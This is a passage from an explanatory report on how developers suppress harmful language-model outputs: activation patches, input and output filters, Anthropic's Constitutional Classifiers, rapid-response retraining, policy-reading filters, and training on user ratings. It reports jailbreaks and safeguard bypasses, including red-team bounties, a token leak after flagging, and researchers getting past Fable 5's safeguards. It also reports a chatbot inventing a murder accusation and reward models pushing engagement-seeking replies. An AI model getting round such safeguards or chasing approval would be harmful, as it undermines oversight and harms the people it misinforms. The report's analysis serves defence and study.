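| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The written instruction was just "Generate safe responses." It would probably do better on a current chatbot, because the Llama models in this test had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. The prefix's results also vary a good deal. In another of the paper's experiments, the same Llama 2 model still had a toxic rate of 43% with a toxicity patch.

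Arif and colleagues also tested three models that other training had made too willing to help with harmful requests. The models gave unsafe answers to between 68% and 70% of 320 such requests. A written instruction lowered this to between 28% and 57%, depending on the model, and the learned prefix lowered it to zero. The prefix also stopped three kinds of *jailbreak*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But the study did not test whether the patched models also refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also give no unsafe answers.

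The toxicity patch slightly lowered two models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects. Llama 2 fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama 3 from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya 23 fell further, from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score in computer security dropped from 66% to 52%. All three models also wrote less fluently by an automatic measure, and Llama 3 declined the most.

Exam scores can miss other kinds of damage. A patch against gender bias cut the share of Vicuna 7B's sentences that contained gendered words from 31% to zero. In the paper's examples, however, the patched model had also stopped responding to what the prompt was about. It continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting in almost the same way, describing both friends as "very social and outgoing" and fond of travel.

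### Distributing and combining patches

A patch for Llama 2 takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full model. Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of GPU time, which Arif and colleagues compare with about 96 hours to train the safer model. The patch saves that time only if a suitable safer model already exists, because it can't be trained without one. The safer model can come from a different family. Patches trained on Aya 23's answers worked on both Llama models.

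Small patch files are most useful to customers who run a model on their own machines. A company that hosts its own chatbot could often switch to the safer model instead. Ordinary users can't apply a patch themselves, because a chat window accepts only text and a patch consists of numbers that don't correspond to any words.

Patches also interfere with one another, which is a serious problem for a developer who expects to fix many faults between releases. Arif and colleagues trained a Llama 2 patch against toxicity and then trained the same patch against gender bias. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 58%, even though they mixed old examples into the new training. After a third round, on refusing harmful requests, it reached 85%. When they instead kept a separate prefix for each problem and used all three together, the rate was 93%. Averaging three separately trained patches into one removed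 almost all of their benefit. The toxic rate was 99%, and the model answered 8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 10% without a patch.

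## Filters that block or replace outputs

A *filter* is a separate check on a model's inputs or outputs. Only a filter can keep an unacceptable output from the user after the model has written it; a system prompt makes such outputs less likely, and a user can object only after reading one. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps producing the same outputs at the same rate, and the filter has to catch them every time. Removing the underlying behaviour requires changing the model.

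### The path of a request

In a product that filters both inputs and outputs, the input filter first checks what the model is about to read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks for Claude Fable models cover saved notes, search results and files as well as the user's latest message, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual. If the input passes, the model generates an answer and the output filter checks it.

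An input filter can stop a request before the model runs, but it checks only the request, so it can't detect an unacceptable answer to a harmless question. Holmen simply asked ChatGPT who he was, and an input filter could have protected him only by blocking every such question about him.

When a filter flags something, the software can end the answer with an error message, replace it with prepared text such as a refusal or a helpline number, or hand the request to another model. Anthropic often hands the request to another model. If a filter flags a request to Fable about hacking or certain areas of biology, the software runs it again on a less capable Opus model, notifies the user and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged message can trigger another handover if it is still in the context,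 so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude have to set up the handover themselves.

Handing a request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's capabilities. This would not have helped Holmen, because a weaker model can generate a false criminal accusation just as easily.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, requests about developing advanced language models could trigger safeguards with no sign to the user. Users who don't know that a filter has changed their answer can't report a mistake. The company soon replaced these safeguards with visible handovers. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, it called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that visible ones take longer to get right because people can probe them.

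### Checking during or after generation

Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it. The filter can check the text along the way, or the product can hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it.

Holding back an answer until it is complete lets the filter check the full text, and the user sees none of a blocked answer. The user has to wait, though: if a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to appear. Checking the answer as it is displayed avoids most of that delay, but the user may read the beginning before the filter blocks the rest. Holmen, for example, would have seen that he "gained attention due to a tragic event" before any mention of a murder.

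A filter can reduce this problem by predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output filter for Claude that updates this prediction after every token. The software stops the answer as soon as the estimated probability that it will be harmful passes a set threshold.

Training such a filter is difficult because each example has one label for the whole text. If two answers share a harmless opening but only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the filter towards a 50% estimate of harm for that opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes the successor to that system, solves this by giving most weight in training to the tokens where the filter assigns the highest probability of harm, so that uncertain openings have little effect. It also averages the scores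 over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not trigger a block. This probably delays some blocks by a few tokens.

The software around the filter can also fail. During tests of the 2025 system, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. That is roughly a hundred words, which is enough to include an unacceptable claim such as an accusation of murder.

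Some checks run separately from the conversation so that they don't delay the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that surveys how the large developers screen traffic, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its most thorough filter this way. Such a check can help with later outputs, but the user may already have read the output it flags.

The case for waiting is stronger with agents, because a half-written command is useless and the software loses little by holding each command until a filter has checked it. The check can still take a lot of computing power. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI uses a significant amount to monitor all tool use by its Astra model outside the company.

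### Three kinds of filter

Operators and developers can choose among three kinds of filter, which differ mainly in how they handle a newly reported output. The times below are rough estimates because testing takes most of the time.

| Kind | What it looks for | How to add a newly reported output | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Exact words, names or patterns | Add the word or pattern | Minutes |
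| Trained classifier | Text that resembles labelled examples | Collect or generate examples, retrain and test | Hours for a small filter, often weeks in a large product |
| Policy-reading model | Text that breaks a written rule | Rewrite the rule and test | Minutes to edit, longer to test |

A word list is the fastest filter to change and the easiest to understand. It is very reliable for the exact strings it contains, but its generality is poor because it misses the same falsehood in other words. Its locality can also be poor. A list that contains a person's name blocks a false accusation against that person, but also a denial of the accusation and a recipe published under that name.

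### Blocked names and the right to correction

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. The best known was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. At least two of the other names were those of people ChatGPT had falsely accused of wrongdoing: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. The sudden stops are consistent with a filter that checks text against a list of words as it appears.

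This kind of block stops the accusation, but it also stops everything true about the person and about everyone else with the same name. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, for example, it could not have sorted a class list that included a pupil with that name.

European law gives people a stronger claim than that. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can demand that a company correct inaccurate personal data about them. In April 2024, noyb used this right in a complaint to the Austrian data protection authority because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure.

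OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company said it could only block data on certain prompts, and noyb objects that the false information stays in the system. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) adds that OpenAI called factual accuracy a matter of ongoing research and could not say where the data came from.

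A filter that blocks a wrong date leaves the reader without the right one, which a correction would supply. The block also applies only in products that run the filter, so the same model could still give the wrong date in another company's product.

OpenAI's position is easier to defend on technical grounds, since the model has no separate record of Schrems's birthday to fix. But instead of blocking the output, a product can put the right date in the context, as ChatGPT does when it finds a reliable web page. This is closer to what the complaint asked for.

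No authority has yet settled the matter in either of noyb's cases. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the file for the first complaint, records that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year. According to noyb, the Irish commission has had the Holmen complaint since at least June 2025.

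The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented story counts as personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks (October 2026), argues that this depends on whether the text appears factual or fictional. By that test, the answer about Holmen would probably count, because it named him, included true details and read like a news report.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

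Word lists can't block a whole subject, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, because there are too many ways to word the same content. Developers use trained classifiers instead, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own.

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the filter should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category in the constitution. Other steps translate and rephrase these examples and add known types of jailbreak. The classifiers are then trained on the results and a large stock of harmless text. To cover a new category, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

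An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks by about 183 active participants, who could earn up to $15,000 for a successful method. None of their 113 reports contained reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product. The improved version and its 2026 successor are much more practical.

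| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of queries |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack figures are not comparable. The 2025 figures come from automated tests with synthetic jailbreaks, in which the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Cunningham and colleagues instead counted how often human testers found a method that got useful answers to most of the forbidden questions. By that measure, an older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate of the new one. The new system's rate is very uncertain, though, because it is based on a single discovery.

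The fall in refusals is also less impressive than it looks. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. They measured the 0.05% rate over a month in which the filter checked real Claude traffic without blocking anything. That rate includes any justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower still.

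The reduction in computing cost is much clearer, and it comes from checking in two stages. In an intermediate version, a small classifier checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one that cost three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The final version therefore replaces the first stage with a *probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The first stage is now almost free, and only 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second, so the average cost falls to about 0.055 units. That is an eightfold saving, which matches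 what they measured.

Using two stages also reduces wrongful refusals. If the probe wrongly flags an exchange, the exchange only gets a closer check, and the user never notices. The second stage combines the scores of the probe and the separate classifier, weighted 55 to 45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The new classifier also checks each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself.

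No filter is complete, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

### Adding a new case quickly

If some outputs will always get through, it matters how fast a developer can respond to the first report. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. They used six published types of jailbreak against three models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an open input filter. For each type, they used a language model to turn the observed examples into 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on those variants and on ordinary queries.

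A classifier trained from a single example of each type of attack cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. Blocking text patterns written by a language model, which is close to using an automatic word list, reduced the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but this method lost much more of its effect on altered attacks. A classifier is slower to update than a list, but it blocks more attacks after the same report.

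After training, the filter wrongly refused only slightly more harmless queries. The increase may be larger on other queries, because the harmless queries used in training came from the same collection as those in the test. The study also assumed that somebody had already spotted the first successful attack, which in practice can take longer than training the filter.

Later work has moved closer to everyday use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its filter adapted to new types of attack in a median of two training updates, though the hardest type took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small filter in a real product through six rounds of retraining, each started after someone confirmed a new threat. Some were new jailbreaks, and others were kinds of harmful content the filter had never covered.

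A few training updates may take minutes or hours, but a large company needs much longer to investigate a report, retest the filter and release it. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model. By 30 June, it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

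The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The added security may not have justified these errors. Anthropic had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable's answers kept little from a determined attacker.

### Filters that follow a written policy

A filter that takes its rules as part of its input can follow new rules without retraining. In 2025, OpenAI released an open model of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model takes a written policy and a piece of text, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find reviews that look fake. If a new kind of unwanted output appears, the operator adds a sentence to the policy, and the filter applies it from the next check.

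OpenAI developed the approach for its own products. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the internal version lets the company update its safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. An operator can also read the filter's written reasoning to see why it blocked a harmless text, then reword the rule that caused it.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it can be slow and expensive to run. The larger version is hardly worth the extra cost for simple moderation, since it has about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but both scored 82.9% on a standard moderation test. The score combines the share of bad texts caught with the share of flags that were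 correct. OpenAI keeps costs down in its own products by using small classifiers to choose which texts the slower filter checks.

Policy-reading filters could be the most useful kind for cases like Holmen's. The answer about him looked like an accurate crime report, so a classifier trained to recognise dangerous or abusive text would probably not have flagged it. An operator could instead write a rule against linking a named private person to a crime unless a source in the context supports the claim. The filter would need access to those sources, and it could misread them. Scores on ordinary moderation tests are a poor guide to how often that would happen.

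### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter can be highly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it blocks an output. Suppose a product generates 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000, are unacceptable. A filter that catches 95% of these blocks 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable outputs, that adds about 10,000 blocks a day. Under 9% of the roughly 10,950 total blocks are then correct.

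More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are unacceptable, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

When *p* is this small, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on *w*, the rate of wrongful blocks. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% stops another 40 unacceptable outputs a day but brings that share to only 9%. Cutting *w* to 0.01% brings it to almost half.

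Such a filter may still be worth having. It makes between ten and eleven wrongful blocks for every correct one, so it does more good than harm if the average unacceptable output is at least eleven times as harmful as a wrongful block. Instructions for a biological weapon are easily that harmful, but mild rudeness is not. A handover lowers the harm of each wrongful block because the user still gets an answer.

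The 50 missed outputs are probably not random. A filter tends to classify similar text the same way, so a false story that gets past it once will often get past it again. Someone who reports a false story therefore can't conclude much from a 95% average. The operator can't easily count the misses, because the log shows only what the filter blocked, and finding what it let through takes sampling tests designed for rare failures.

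### Over-blocking

Developers can choose to accept many wrongful blocks, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, including questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or a laboratory result. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that a filter that could separate such requests from ordinary ones would take weeks or months to build. The very broad filter let people with other questions use the model in the meantime.

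Anthropic took about two months to narrow the filter. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the version released in August reduced biology handovers by about 85%. This is good evidence of less over-blocking, since the first version had blocked so much harmless material. Anthropic didn't report how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses.

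Fable 5 still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design after the update, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Better training can only partly solve this, because a scientist working on a vaccine and someone planning an attack may need to grow the same pathogen and may ask identical questions. A filter that checks only the text can't tell the two people apart, so Anthropic plans to give verified researchers separate access.

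Developers sometimes block harmless questions from one group of users on purpose. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that OpenAI's new restrictions apply even to a question that "appears harmless". A teenager writing a history essay may get less help than an adult who asks the same question.

Users can complain about a visible block, and Anthropic says their reports help it narrow its filters. People are less likely to complain about outputs that a filter wrongly lets through, especially when those outputs harm someone other than the user. A developer who adjusts a filter mainly in response to complaints may therefore make it too permissive.

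## How ratings become a training signal, and why one rating changes little

A filter doesn't change the model's weights. For most users, the easiest way to request such a change is the thumbs-down button under the answer. One click has to pass through many stages before it can affect a later checkpoint, and it may be dropped at any of them.

### Whether the company keeps the rating

Someone who rates an answer usually shares much more than the rating. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training, but it may still train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-down on an answer in it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, users who turn off the "Keep activity" setting keep their future chats out of training unless they submit feedback. When they submit feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and trained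 staff review the material. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID and may train on it. Detaching the ID protects the user's privacy but probably makes it hard to tell the user later what became of the complaint.

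Business customers get different terms. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, and its Playground, a web page where customers try out models, shows a thumbs-down button only if the customer has turned on feedback sharing. Anthropic doesn't train on business chats by default either, but it may train on chats that employees rate, according to its page of the same name for businesses. The page adds that an organisation's owner can switch the rating buttons off. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that, in the research tool Gemini Notebook, Google does not review or train on content from Workspace accounts, which businesses and schools use, even if the user rates an answer.

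Gemini's menu also has a "Report legal issue" option, which people covered by European privacy law can use to ask to have false personal data corrected. That would suit someone in Holmen's position much better than a thumbs-down, because it starts a request about one person instead of adding to a general pool of ratings.

### From a click to training data

Few companies explain what they do with ratings, but two papers from Meta describe it in detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot left on about 0.1% of messages. Each of their million examples had a conversation, an answer, and a label of 1 if the answer had received a heart or 0 if it hadn't. An answer with a thumbs-down therefore got the same label as an unrated one.

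*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained small models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-down and written complaints, but used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions only to select training examples. The main score came from paid annotators who compared answers, because user data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Both of these products aim to please and engage people, so developers of other products may give more weight to a thumbs-down.

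A conversation also has to be selected as training data. Nie and colleagues first apply safety and privacy filters, which aim to remove anything that identifies a person or organisation. A complaint about a false story is likely to be filtered out if the story names someone. They then remove some of the prompts that closely resemble one another, so a hundred complaints about the same question may be reduced to a few. They also cap each character's share of the conversations at 3%.

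Developers also have to guess how carefully users chose. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and a user in a hurry may click on either. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate each user's attentiveness. The two answers come from different models, one stronger than the other. If a share *p* of people would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness *η* chooses it with probability

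1/2 + *η*(*p* − 1/2).

A fully attentive user (*η* = 1) picks the stronger model's answer with probability *p*, and a completely careless one (*η* = 0) picks it half the time. If *p* is 80%, a user halfway between them picks it 65% of the time. Cai and Li fit this formula to each user's past choices and drop the least attentive users before training.

In one test, a fifth of the users chose between answers mostly at random. Dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, the filter didn't help, because careful and careless users then looked the same. Cai and Li simulated all their users with a reward model, so the test doesn't show how attentive real users are. The filter could also drop careful users who often have good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer, because they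 would look like people clicking at random. The developer would then lose complaints that most people don't share.

Training is fairly quick, taking Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 specialised chips. Collecting data, annotating it and testing the result take longer. Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. A rating kept through every stage may therefore take weeks to affect what users see, though some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, have been retrained much more often.

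### How ratings become scores

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

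A thumbs-down rates a single answer, so a developer who needs comparisons has to pair the disliked answer with another answer to the same question. Alternatively, the developer can train a model to predict the reaction directly, as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

Suppose 10,000 people compare two answers, and 6,000 prefer *a* while 4,000 prefer *b*. The best-fitting gap is ln(6,000/4,000), or about 0.405. One more vote for *a* raises it by about 0.00017, to ln(6,001/4,000). The predicted chance that the next person prefers *a* rises from 60% to 60.004%.

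In a real chatbot, unlike in this example, an exact answer such as the one about Holmen may only ever get one rating. With a single rating and no other information, the formula would push the gap towards infinity, since that makes the observed choice as probable as possible. Real reward models avoid this because they calculate every score from the text using the same set of weights, instead of storing a separate score for each answer. Those weights have to fit all the ratings at once, which limits the effect of any single one.

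The resulting scores often disagree with individual people. The last reward model that Nie and colleagues evaluated agreed with annotators on about 75% of comparisons drawn from existing chats and 65% of those made during live chats. They also had three annotators judge the same pairs. Training on these judgements raised a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from 59%, when it was tested against the label of one randomly chosen annotator. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. A single judgement about which answer is more engaging is very noisy. Judgements about facts should be more consistent if the raters know the facts.

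### How a rating spreads to other answers

Because a reward model shares its weights across all answers, one rating also changes the scores of answers that nobody rated. The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum, *r*(*a*) = *θ* · *φ*(*a*), where *φ*(*a*) is a list of numbers describing the answer and *θ* is a list of weights. When someone prefers *a* to *b*, one small training step changes the score of any third answer *c* by

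*s*(1 − *P*) × *φ*(*c*) · (*φ*(*a*) − *φ*(*b*)).

Here *s* is the size of the step and *P* is the probability the model had already given that choice, so a rating has little effect when *P* is high. The last part measures how much *c* has in common with whatever distinguishes *a* from *b*. Answers gain if they resemble *a* in those distinguishing features and lose if they resemble *b*.

The formula does not show which of those features the person cared about. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names early in the alphabet. A thumbs-down on the story about Holmen could likewise lower the scores of all crime reports about named people, including accurate ones, or of answers with a similar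 length and tone.

Han and colleagues found that users often left a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and that a model trained too strongly on these reactions began to produce closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. OpenAI had a similar problem when it gave user ratings more influence over GPT-4o.

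Developers can use ratings to correct a broad unwanted behaviour if they know what to look for and collect enough comparisons that target it. When Meta's AI characters answered Hindi speakers in English, Nie and colleagues found that the reward model favoured English answers. They collected extra comparisons to correct this and trained the chat model on examples of its failures. On a hard test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

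Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest asking raters directly. After each choice, their system lists in plain words what it has inferred about the person's preferences, and the person can remove or change each item. In experiments with about 900 people, who chose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas, these edits further improved predictions of later choices. Chatbot answers may be harder for the system, because the features it found accounted for only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14% to 17% in the other subject areas studied.

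### What pooling loses

A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and *a* gravely harms the other 30%. If everyone votes honestly, the fitted score of *a* is higher than *b*'s by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If *a* benefits each person in the majority by 1 point and harms everyone else by 10 points, its average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points. The fitted gap would still be about 0.85 if the harm were 1,000 points.

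*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most students a little time but deprives others of information they need to afford college.

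Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as a *Borda count*, a voting method that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the Borda ranking is still its target.

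A Borda count can rank an answer above one that most people prefer to it. If 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, the count ranks B above A.

| Answer | Wins against the first alternative | Wins against the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B | 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A | 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A | 0% against B | 22.5% |

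B gets the highest score, although 55% of raters prefer A. Without C, A would win. An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers the developer included in the comparisons. Raters also have a reason to be dishonest. If everyone in the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. The resulting ranking is still correct when people's individual departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. That is plausible for matters such as style, but much less so for an answer that harms a few people badly. Giving less weight to strong preferences isn't always wrong, since a system that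 followed the most extreme ones could also be dangerous.

In Holmen's case, the minority was one man. Most raters would not have known that the story was false, and some might have preferred its detail to an honest "I don't know".

### Ways to protect a minority

One response is to fit a separate score for each group of raters and require an answer to do reasonably well with all of them. The developer then has to know which group each rater belongs to, and this conflicts with removing users' identities. Small groups may also supply too few ratings, and the method wouldn't help someone who is the only person harmed.

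Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagree or have judged by different standards. They tested this on comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. For a set of jailbreak prompts, they checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

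| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. These figures describe only the scoring, and a finished chatbot might behave differently after training.

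When the developer knows which standard each rater applied, keeping the scores separate is more direct. Han and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness, one for safety and one for hearts, each with its own prompts. Users left 9.7% more hearts when the hearts score had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3. Average helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Separate scores let a developer see this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the weights.

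Later researchers have turned to voting theory, and Wojtowicz and colleagues mention game-theoretic and axiomatic approaches. A game-theoretic method searches for a mix of answers that no other answer would beat in a majority vote, which would favour A in the example above. An axiomatic method starts from conditions that a fair rule should meet, such as never ranking an answer below one that every rater likes less. Both can avoid some odd results of a Borda count, but if they use only comparisons, they still can't distinguish a small annoyance from a catastrophe.

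Developers can use written rules to settle some questions regardless of what most raters prefer. For example, a developer could forbid unsupported accusations against private people and have another model check answers against that rule during training, much as a filter that reads a written policy does after release. The weakness of this approach is that the checking model may not recognise that an accusation is unsupported.

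### Why the probability never reaches zero

Even a perfect score would not remove an output completely, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In its standard form, reinforcement learning looks for the probabilities *π* that maximise the average score minus this penalty:

Σ *π*(*y*)*r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)].

The sums run over every possible output *y* to one prompt. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model's probabilities *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

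Giving a little more probability to an output changes this total at a rate of

*r*(*y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)] − *β*.

At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every output, or else moving some probability from one output to another would improve the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for *π* gives

*π*(*y*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> / *Z*,

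where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is always greater than zero, so any output that was possible before training remains possible, however low its score, as long as the score is finite.

Suppose an unacceptable output has a probability of 1%, and training lowers its score by 3*β* while leaving all other scores unchanged. Its probability is multiplied by e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, and falls to about 0.05%. The output would still appear about 500 times per million answers to that prompt. Reducing this to one per million would require lowering the score by about 9.2*β* in total.

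By the same formula, one vote changes little. If *β* is 0.1 and a single vote lowers the score by 0.00017, an output that appeared 10,000 times per million would then appear about 9,983 times.

Repeated training can reduce the rate further. If the developer uses the corrected model as the next reference model, a second drop of 3*β* reduces 500 cases per million to about 25. Nie and colleagues similarly update the reference model gradually toward newer checkpoints. A weaker penalty also allows larger changes, but it lets the model drift further in ways the developer didn't intend.

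### Outputs that training never samples

The formula describes an ideal result, and actual training may not come close to it for rare outputs. Reinforcement learning can directly penalise only outputs that the model generates during training. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples ((1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37).

Developers also spread their samples over many prompts. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each and sampled four answers per example, or roughly five million answers in total. The prompts might not include a question about one private citizen. If the question appeared once, and the model told the false story in one out of fifty answers on average, there would be a 92% chance that none of the four sampled answers contained it.

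Training on similar outputs may still help, because the same weights produce all of the model's outputs. If the model learns to admit ignorance about many obscure people, it will probably invent fewer stories about others. But the developer cannot assume that the improvement extends to a particular person without testing it.

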